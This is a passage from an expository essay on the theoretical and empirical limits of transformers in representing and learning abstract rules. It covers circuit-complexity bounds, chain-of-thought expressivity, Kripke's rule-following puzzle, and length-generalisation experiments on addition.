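The formula is exact at every whole number from 0 to 10 and joins those points with straight lines, so it is never off by more than ¼ in that range. Doubling the number of units would reduce the largest error there to 1/16. But above 10 the network continues its last straight line, so it gives 290 for the square of 20 instead of 400.

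Landgrebe and Smith's earlier objections, that training may not find the weights and that human behaviour follows no fixed function, don't count against a transformer's ability to represent an abstract rule. Squaring a number and reversing a list are fixed functions. Even when the rule changes, a fixed function can apply the right one if the input states which rule is in force, as when a prompt explains the rules of an invented game.

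Landgrebe and Smith also point out that the theorem covers only bounded sets of inputs, and this restriction does bear on abstraction. A person who understands squaring can square 20 as well as 10, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network that can square numbers up to 10 can also square 20. For a wider range there is a different network with more units, just as the earlier formula for XOR needed another term for each additional bit. A fine enough table of stored values would also approximate any continuous function on a bounded set. So the theorem is weak support for the view that networks can abstract, because it is equally true of networks that only memorise.

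Unlike these networks, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a single setting of the weights produces an answer for inputs of any length. We can then ask which rules a single setting can compute correctly at every length.

### What one pass can do

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) answers this question by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes some 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

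The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate does a very simple calculation, and the gates in each layer work at the same time, so a fixed depth means a fixed number of rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains the basic method of proof, which is to replace each part of each layer with a small circuit. Threshold gates can compute the averages that attention needs in a fixed number of rounds, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so the circuit has a fixed depth, as TC⁰ requires.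 *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the analysis to levels of precision that "go far beyond what is practical to compute with", so the limit isn't just a result of rounding.

Some completely general rules belong to this class, including exact addition of numbers of any length. The addition method in the earlier section on compression looked at only one neighbouring column and failed on 445 + 555. The exact rule is that a column receives a carry when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. Here the units add up to 10 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry and the answer is 1,000. This condition can be checked for every column at the same time, because no column depends on its neighbour's result. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ if their vectors can grow with the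 input, so one pass of such a transformer is enough for exact addition.

Keeping track of shuffled cups is harder than keeping track of a light switch. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, with cup E in position 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the final row is EDABC, with cup E in position 1. The order of events doesn't matter for a light switch, because we only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even, and threshold gates are good at counting.

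Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use shuffled balls to illustrate what a transformer probably cannot do in a single pass. Tracking the balls correctly through every possible sequence of swaps is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If threshold circuits of fixed depth could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe they can't. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), the problem is just as hard if every swap is between neighbours. Merrill and colleagues show that a less artificial task, following a chess game from a list of moves that gives only the starting and finishing squares, contains the same problem. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) adds that other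 tracking tasks in this family can be converted into the ball-shuffling problem.

To see why depth matters, suppose two people each work out the combined effect of half the swaps, and a third person combines their results. By dividing the work again and again, a team could combine 8 swaps in three rounds, about 1,000 in ten and about a million in twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly but never stops growing, whereas a given transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each round took four layers, a network with 100 layers could manage $2^{25}$ swaps, or about 33 million. The limit therefore concerns a rule that has to hold for every $n$, and says little about shuffles of ordinary length. (Training may do much worse than this. In Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal's experiments, transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn a closely related task.)

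Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, so one pass might still be able to track the cups. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes training on a massive scale possible. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates its internal state, can track the cups easily, but it has to process the tokens in order. A transformer processes all the positions in a training text at once, which makes training much faster on modern hardware. They conjecture that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They also state that their theorem applies to exact answers on large enough inputs, but not to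 models that can read back their own output.

### Writing down each step

Language models do read back their own output. Suppose the model writes the whole row of cups after each swap (CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA). To write the next row, it needs only the latest row and the next swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every step of a shuffle of any length. The network also has to find the right swap in the prompt, which it can do by matching the number of rows written so far with the swap's place in the list. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks of this kind, especially for networks with few layers.

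The same method works for any program. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Every ordinary program has a Turing machine that computes the same thing. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that imitates it step by step, a property called Turing completeness.

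A feedforward layer can hold the table of rules, but the network has nowhere to store the tape, so Pérez and colleagues reconstruct it from the record of earlier steps. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Adding up the moves gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the head is now at cell 1. It was last there on the machine's second step, and the cell still contains whatever the machine wrote then. One attention layer adds up the moves, and another finds the most recent visit to the same cell and copies the symbol. The construction needs one layer to read the input and three to generate the steps. For a machine with $q$ states and $s$ symbols, its vectors have $2q + 4s + 11$ numbers, which is only 71 for 20 states and 5 symbols.

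The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision and hard attention, which puts all the weight on the best-matching positions, whereas real transformers spread it with softmax. Later work has weakened both assumptions. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) establishes the result for ordinary softmax attention, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length.

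Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it writes. Let $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, and let $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set that some transformer can solve by writing about $t(n)$ tokens before it answers. They proved that

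$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big),$$

where the tilde means that we ignore logarithmic factors. In words, a transformer can imitate each step of a Turing machine by writing one token. A Turing machine can also imitate the transformer, but it needs roughly the square of the number of steps, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

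| Tokens written | Number if $n$ = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | 10 | Little more, with no known practical example |
| About $n$ | 1,000 | Track the cups, or follow any process with finitely many states |
| About $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

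The positive results in the table also assume hard attention that averages over ties, along with slight changes to how the network normalises its vectors and which positions it attends to.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that allowing slightly more steps always makes new problems solvable. For example, a transformer can solve some problems in about $n^{1.01}$ written steps but not in any fixed multiple of $n$, where $n$ is the prompt's length. Unlike the limit on one pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, so a developer who caps a model's reasoning at a fixed multiple of the prompt's length prevents it from solving some problems. But the same is true of every computer with a time limit, and computer scientists proved a similar theorem for Turing machines in 1965.

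### Idealised and physical computers

Actual transformers are not Turing-complete. They store numbers with a fixed number of bits and can process only a limited amount of text at once, for instance 256,000 tokens. *Big Bird* (2020), which describes a transformer for long texts, notes that without arbitrary precision a transformer is a finite state machine, so it has a limited number of possible states and can't imitate every Turing machine.

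The same is true of any physical computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, so it has an enormous but finite number of states. It can't multiply two numbers that are too long to fit in its memory. We still say that it multiplies, rather than only approximates multiplication, because the same program would give the right answer on a machine with more memory. We also say that people know how to multiply, even though they eventually run out of paper and time when working by hand.

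The assumption that precision grows with length is also fairly mild, because each doubling of the length requires only one more bit. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, and numbering a billion takes 30. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* keeps the precision constant and instead lets the vectors lengthen with the logarithm of the input length. With $T$ written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

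The limit on text is more noticeable. If each swap takes two tokens in the prompt and each row of cups takes five, about 36,000 swaps fit in 256,000 tokens. A system that read the swaps from a file and deleted old rows could continue past that point, because only the latest row matters. A person could do the same by crossing out each row after writing the next.

A more serious difference between a transformer and an ordinary program is the amount of computation each needs. A short program can track ten million swaps in seconds, while a large language model must run its whole network for every token. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice. The theorems also assume that the network produces the right token every time, but developers often have a model choose its tokens partly at random. These are good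 reasons to give a language model a programming tool, but they don't show that it can't represent the rule.

### Programs and circuits

Some sceptics of scaling object that neural networks resemble circuits, while intelligence requires something more like a program. A program works with variables, so an instruction such as "swap the contents of positions 1 and 3" applies whatever the contents are. It can also repeat an instruction as often as the input requires. A circuit has fixed wiring, and each gate acts once. The sceptics conclude that networks without programs will hit a limit, though some accept that attention may be overcoming this limit. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, similarly objects that neural networks are "static function approximators" that cannot restructure themselves.

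This is a fair description of the network that squared numbers between 0 and 10, but it fits a transformer less well. Attention can copy whatever is in position 3 to position 1 using the same weights whether position 3 contains A or E, which makes the copying an operation on a variable. One pass still can't repeat an instruction indefinitely, but a model can do so by writing out its steps and reading them back.

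A transformer can also follow a procedure that isn't built into its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed one that takes the description of a TC⁰ circuit as part of its input and evaluates the circuit correctly. Turing showed that a single universal machine can simulate any other machine whose description is on its tape. A transformer that uses written steps to simulate this universal machine can run any program written into its prompt, with no change to its weights.

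The sceptics' opponents also reply that the argument would apply to people. A brain has a finite number of neurons and connections, so it is as much a circuit as an artificial neural network is, yet people can follow programs. The sceptics answer that being finite doesn't make something a mere circuit. A laptop is strictly a finite state machine, but it is more useful to describe it as a general computer, and the same may be true of a brain, depending on how its neurons connect. I think this answer is right, but it also applies to a transformer that writes out its steps.

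The sceptics' better argument is about training rather than representation. They accept that a network could in principle implement a system of symbols and rules, but doubt that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, would produce one. Brains probably don't learn this way, so brains and networks may end up with very different structures. Others add that digital computers already build exact symbols out of continuous voltages, so the hard part is keeping the symbols exact and learning to do so.

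### How much of the claim survives

The in-principle claim is false for a model that may write before it answers, in the same idealised sense in which any computer can run any program. Someone could still defend the claim by arguing that human abstraction involves something no computer can do, but that argument would not be specific to transformers. Landgrebe and Smith don't argue this, and write that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

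A narrower version of the claim is probably true of models that have to answer immediately. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no single transformer can follow certain step-by-step rules in one pass correctly on inputs of every length. But this limit depends on how many operations a task requires in sequence, not on how abstract the task is. A transformer can add two numbers of any length in one pass, which requires a general rule, but it probably can't track five cups through any number of swaps that way, even though this takes little abstraction. People have a similar limit, since nobody could glance at a list of 1,000 swaps and name a cup's final position.

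A model that could follow a rule by writing out steps may still never learn to write the right steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised form of learning in which a model must extend its written reasoning beyond the lengths seen in training. With a fixed vocabulary, they could guarantee success only on problems within TC⁰, so writing out steps lost its theoretical advantage. That advantage returned when the model had a growing supply of special tokens for labelling positions.

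## Whether training on finite examples finds the general rule

Even if suitable weights exist, training has to find them among all the other weights that fit the same examples. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules disagree about cases outside the set. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a puzzle on this in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, and three researchers at the University of Toulouse have since applied the puzzle to language models.

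### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is a function called quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All your earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, so you can't refute the sceptic by pointing to them. The sceptic agrees that addition gives 125, but denies that anything in your past makes addition the function you meant.

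Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat a language model's training data as its history of use. They infer that good performance on the training distribution, or on any finite set of cases outside it, doesn't by itself establish that the model has the general rule. They recommend also testing abstraction, which here means replacing particular numbers with variables, and recursion, which means applying a fixed procedure repeatedly to its own results.

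### Formulas and supplied rules

Barman and colleagues tested abstraction in ten models, with 135 million to 70 billion weights, using 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day; she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. Each model had to solve the second problem directly, write a formula for the first, $(a-b-c)d$, and apply its own formula to the second, which gives $(347-89-53)\times 17 = 3{,}485$.

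Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the problems directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When they had to apply their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With quantities of up to 13 digits, those scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula over 85% of the time.

These results suggest that calculation was a bigger problem than abstraction. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B found the right formula, it solved 181 with ordinary numbers and 90 with very large ones. The models had no calculator, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the test is weak evidence about systems that use either. Most people would also do badly at 13-digit arithmetic under such conditions.

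In a test with 190 simpler problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0% of the time but the right formula only 64.7% of the time. The scoring was stricter for formulas because it counted an equivalent formula in a different form as wrong. With five worked examples in the prompt, some of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers.

The recursion test is more damaging. The prompt described column addition as adding the last digits, removing them and repeating. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. If a model had the same chance of an error at every digit, 90% accuracy at five digits would become $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ at 35. Qwen's decline is therefore only a little steeper than a constant error rate would produce, while Llama's is much steeper.

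However, Qwen3-32B wasn't following the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct steps. Over all the lengths tested, it removed the last digits correctly almost every time, but its carries were right in only 49.4% of steps, about the same as if it had always written the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 for every digit of the result, so its steps led to 100,000, but its final answer was the correct one, 96,460. The proofs that written steps make a transformer more powerful assume that the network writes the right steps and uses them, but Qwen3-32B often wrote wrong steps and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

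OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-8B differed much more in their derivations than in their answers on a test of 500 yes-or-no geometry questions. Each prompt stated the criterion to apply. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Qwen3-8B answered 66.2% correctly and gave a sound derivation for 64.8%.

### A few digits too many

Barman and colleagues also trained six models on addition and tested them on numbers slightly longer than any in the training data. Some of the results follow.

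| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Within training length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | Added number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
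| | Added number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | Added number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

They tried six remedies, by their own count. The column decoder replaces the usual output with a component that gives the answer digit by digit, starting with the units. The added features supply each number's value alongside its text, and Abacus positions mark each digit's place within its number. Each of these helped, but accuracy still dropped sharply beyond the training length.

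For the remaining remedies, they used a different task, judging whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B to assume the statement is true, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and moderate sequences but not on long ones. They also trained small transformers on sequences of up to 40 numbers, with or without the intermediate steps, and with either softmax or an alternative in the attention layers. Training on the steps let the models handle longer sequences, but they still failed beyond a certain length.

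Better access to the relevant information didn't solve the problem either. Training with the added features raised how often a simple linear formula could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal vectors from 12.7% to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

### The same puzzle for people

Kripke's argument was originally about people. Each person has done only finitely many sums, so if a finite history leaves a model's rule undetermined, it leaves ours undetermined too. The argument can't show that people have an ability that models lack unless something else settles which rule people follow. Barman and colleagues consider several things that might settle it.

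One possible answer is that the rule is a disposition. A model that has learned to add is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if nobody ever asks. One objection is that we'd still need to know that this is a disposition to add and not to "quadd", a rule that matches addition on every sum tested so far but differs on others. This is a good objection to someone who claims to know the rule from a finite number of tests. But for most practical purposes we want to know what the model does, and its weights already determine its output for 68 + 57, whether or not anyone has checked.

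Another candidate is inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Barman and colleagues answer that being able to program a transformer with any computable procedure doesn't give it a general ability to learn new rules. They're right, but people also need an inductive bias to learn addition from a few sums. The Abacus researchers write, in discussing their result, that the bias "is doing most of the work".

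They also consider learning in the limit, in which a learner may revise its guess as examples arrive. For example, a learner could believe "all the numbers are positive" until it meets a counterexample, and would then need to change its mind only once. They object that this approach assumes the words keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which is what the sceptic doubts.

Kripke's own solution was that shared practice makes an answer correct. The answer has to survive correction by a community of speakers, and no private fact about the speaker is needed. Barman and colleagues think this favours people, because other speakers continually correct a person, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements. That contrast is fair for a benchmark but weaker for a model in use, since users correct it in conversation and developers correct it through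 further training. The researchers also point out that community correction doesn't explain which ability produces the correct answers.

No finite test could satisfy Kripke's sceptic, including the tests that Barman and colleagues recommend. Those tests are better understood as ordinary evidence. A model that fails on seven-digit sums hasn't learned addition, and one that succeeds on 100-digit sums probably has, or has learned something very close to it. The useful question is then which learners are biased towards the right rule. Some bias is unavoidable, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on unseen cases, on average across every possible rule.

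### Equal loss and different behaviour

The training objective can't always supply this bias. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that two models can have the same loss on training and test data and still behave differently elsewhere. The amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

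$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If a text $x$ never occurs in the data, then $p(x) = 0$ and its term in the loss is zero. The loss therefore does not constrain how the model continues an opening that never occurs.

Researchers trained a transformer on strings such as aaabbb, which obey two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding two b's. When given eight-symbol prompts that broke the second rule, the transformer produced equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, one trained with extra helpful examples and the other with misleading ones, reached the same minimal loss but scored very differently on this test.

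Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since the loss didn't reward it. They compare it with zero for an untrained network, but this is a weak baseline because a model that stopped after a random number of b's would also get some prompts right. Still, the experiment shows that a model with a perfect test score can behave well or badly outside the data. They prove a similar result for in-context learning, where two models can have almost the same loss although only one of them learns from examples in the prompt.

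### A preference for simple rules

Even before training, a network can be more likely to compute some rules than others. Take a single unit that receives two bits and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible rules for two bits, and only two are constant, giving the same output for every input. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit computes one of those two rules about 55% of the time. It never computes XOR. Larger networks can compute more complicated rules, but researchers have proposed that they are also more likely to compute simple ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

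Simplicity bias gives a practical answer to Kripke's sceptic. A definition of quus has to include the whole definition of plus and an exception that gives 5 when either number is 57 or more, so a learner that prefers the shortest rule will choose plus. But a rule's length depends on the language we write it in. A rule that is short in English or Python may be long when built from a transformer's layers.

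In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore measure simplicity in a programming language made for transformers. The instructions in RASP correspond to operations that transformer layers can perform, and their version, RASP-L, leaves out those that seem hard to learn. RASP-L has no loops. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

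"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably extend a rule to longer inputs than it was trained on if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to carry out the rule at every length, the rule must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs.

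### Length as a test of the rule

Length generalisation is a clean test of this conjecture because the rule stays the same and only the length of the input changes. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
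| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a list without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a list with repeated symbols | None found | Fails |
| Add two numbers | None found for the usual format | No better than chance with five extra tokens |
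| Decide whether the number of 1s is odd | None found | No better than chance with five extra tokens |

The two copying tasks are almost equally easy for a person, but they differ for a model because only one requires it to track its position. To copy "a c d b", the model can look up the symbol it has just written and write whatever came after it in the original, which works at any length. In "a b a a b", however, a is followed by b in one place and by a in another, so the model has to track exactly how far it has got.

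Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to make addition easier. They put a letter before each digit to mark its column and had the model write the answer from right to left, so 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9". To write each digit, the model needs only the digits in that column and the carry, which it can work out from the previous column's digits and answer. In most training runs, the model could add 50-digit numbers perfectly once the training numbers were longer than about 40 digits, even when a carry passed through every column, as in 381 + 619.

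When answers were written in the usual order, column letters let the models solve random sums but not sums with long carries. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a shortcut that ignores them fits the training data well. When the researchers changed the training data to include carries of all lengths, the models learned to solve sums with long carries as well. This supports the third condition, and György and colleagues proposed the same remedy in the form of well-chosen examples.

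The conjecture predicts the results of these experiments well, but the researchers don't claim that the networks contain RASP-L programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the underlying mechanism. It argues that a large transformer with random weights is likely to mix many computations together chaotically, so a task may be hard to learn even if a short program can solve it.

### Which rules are sure to extend

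*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner sees the correct output for every input up to length $n/2$. It chooses a transformer $T_n$ that fits them all and is close to the minimum on a measure of complexity based on the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights. For a certain class of rules, there is some length $N_0$ beyond which every $T_n$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$.

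The proof also shows how a learner can avoid Kripke's puzzle. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate procedures, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the examples are long enough, only correct procedures remain. A sum that includes a number of 57 or more rules out quus. Other versions of quus might go wrong only above a million, but stating ever larger thresholds eventually takes more complexity than the limit allows.

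The class includes every rule that can be written in C-RASP, a programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, for instance, by counting both and comparing the totals, but it can't decide whether a count is odd. Huang and colleagues also prove that addition and copying arbitrary strings are outside the class. For any rule in the class, the information from the first half of an input of length $2N$ that is needed to process the second half fits in a constant multiple of $\log N$ bits. Copying a string of 1,000 random bits, by contrast, requires keeping all 1,000 bits.

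They tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, training on lengths up to 50 and testing up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers applied the rule to longer strings in those 13 languages but failed to in the other four. One of the four requires recognising strings in which the last symbol other than e is b, which a person would find trivial.

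A transformer can represent addition of any length in one pass, as the previous section explained, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this idealised learner will find that solution. Training therefore seems to reliably extend fewer rules to longer inputs than a transformer can represent. The theorem covers only transformers with no position information or with a separate learned vector for each position, so other designs might do better. It also assumes a perfect fit to all short inputs and doesn't give the size of $N_0$.

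Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that in general nobody can calculate how long the training examples must be. For C-RASP programs up to a given size, there is always some finite length by which any two programs with different rules will have given different outputs on at least one input. But no algorithm can compute an upper bound on that length for every size, even for programs equivalent to transformers with two layers. Such an algorithm could also decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

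For transformers with fixed precision, as real ones have, the required length of the training strings is bounded, but the bound grows exponentially with the size of the program. If the required length doubled with each extra symbol in the program, a program of 40 symbols could need a training string about a trillion symbols long. These are worst cases, and they apply to any learner that needs to be certain of such rules, including a person. A learner with a good bias may guess the rule much sooner without being able to prove it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) relates the length of the training examples to their number, and argues that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones.

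Making models larger seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Nogueira and others in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers was enough for adding 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

### From 20 digits to 100

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that lining up digits is harder for transformers than adding them. Transformers usually number positions from the start of the text. If we write 4321 + 4321 with the units first, as "1234 + 1234", the units digits are at positions 1 and 6, but the second would be further along if the first number were longer. Their Abacus embeddings restart the count at each number, so digits with the same place value get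 the same position vector.

The vectors for high positions also needed some training, so the numbering in training examples started from a random value between 1 and 100. A 20-digit sum might use positions 1 to 20 in one example and 81 to 100 in another.

After a day of training on a single graphics processor, using numbers of up to 20 digits, the best networks correctly solved up to 99% of sums with 100-digit numbers. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings was 92.9% accurate on sums beyond the training length. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the researchers also fed the input into each layer again and reused the same layers several times. The networks could handle numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length, compared with 2.5 times in the best earlier work.

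The limit of about 120 digits arose because training reached only position 120, since the highest starting value was 100 and an answer could have up to 21 digits. Vectors for later positions stayed untrained, like the weights from the fifth digit in Marcus's experiment. McLeish and colleagues note that a wider range of starting values would raise the limit. In a sense the network had learned a kind of quus with a threshold at 120 digits, but the threshold existed because the later position vectors were untrained, not because the network had failed to learn carrying.

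These results are far better than the 34.2% that Barman and colleagues got from Qwen3-0.6B with Abacus positions at just three or four extra digits. The amount of training may explain part of the gap. McLeish and colleagues trained new networks on 20 million sums, whereas Barman and colleagues adapted a pretrained language model with 50,000. The later study's sharp drop is therefore weak evidence about what more thorough training could achieve.

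Length generalisation can also be fragile. McLeish and colleagues report that in earlier work by Yongchao Zhou and others, some networks that used column letters were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others scored zero at 90, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The Abacus method was also much less successful at sorting. After training on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, no version sorted more than 4.5% of lists correctly when both limits rose to 30.

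Other researchers have changed the network itself. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets the network repeat its layers more often for longer problems, which improved results on copying, parity and addition. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) continues this work on inputs up to three times the training length. It also notes that ordinary transformers still struggle with binary addition unless they get column markers.

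*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) claims that such methods all stop at two or three times the training length, but McLeish and colleagues had already reached six times the training length. The paper's standard for understanding addition is also too strict. It holds that a model with 95% accuracy has completely failed to understand addition, but a person who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a 100-digit sum.

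*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that extending a rule to much longer inputs is still hard to do reliably, even with careful tuning. Having the model summarise its work at intervals avoids part of the problem. In the paper's Sudoku experiments, each segment of reasoning stays about as long as those in training, while the total length varies by orders of magnitude.

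According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), the best transformer variants score 64.5% on a standard test of extending binary addition. Only one of the networks it compares extends the rule successfully. That network reads and writes on a tape, and its best scores depend on a special move its designers added by hand.

### Formats made by hand

In many of the best results on addition, researchers changed the format by reversing the digits, labelling the columns or restarting the position numbers. None of these changes includes a method for carrying. The networks learned that from examples, and in the best case applied it to numbers five or six times longer than those in training. So ordinary gradient descent can find weights that generalise addition to longer numbers.

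But the designers also supplied part of the solution by building into the input their knowledge that digits with the same place value belong together. If a network can extend a rule only with this kind of help, its success depends partly on the designer's knowledge of the task. This counts against the view that present training is enough for AGI, because nobody will have prepared a suitable format for an entirely new task. The poor results on sorting suggest that a format made for one task may not help much with another.

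Barman and colleagues say that successes with such methods are consistent with their argument, since the methods add structure beyond the finite examples. But then no success could count against their argument, because every learner that generalises has some structure beyond its examples. It is more useful to ask where the structure comes from and whether it works for many rules or only one.

People also get help with formats. Place-value notation took centuries to develop, and schools teach children to write sums in columns. An adult adding two 100-digit numbers printed on a single line would probably first copy them one above the other. The difference is that the adult would choose this layout without anyone supplying it.

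A language model that writes before it answers could do something similar, for instance by labelling the digits itself. Researchers could test this by giving the model an unfamiliar task in an awkward format and checking whether it rewrites the task. The model would have to choose a format that suits a transformer, which may not be the one a person would choose. Zhou and colleagues found that their networks became less accurate at finding the most frequent symbol when they had to write out intermediate steps that seem natural to people.

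## What has been found inside trained networks

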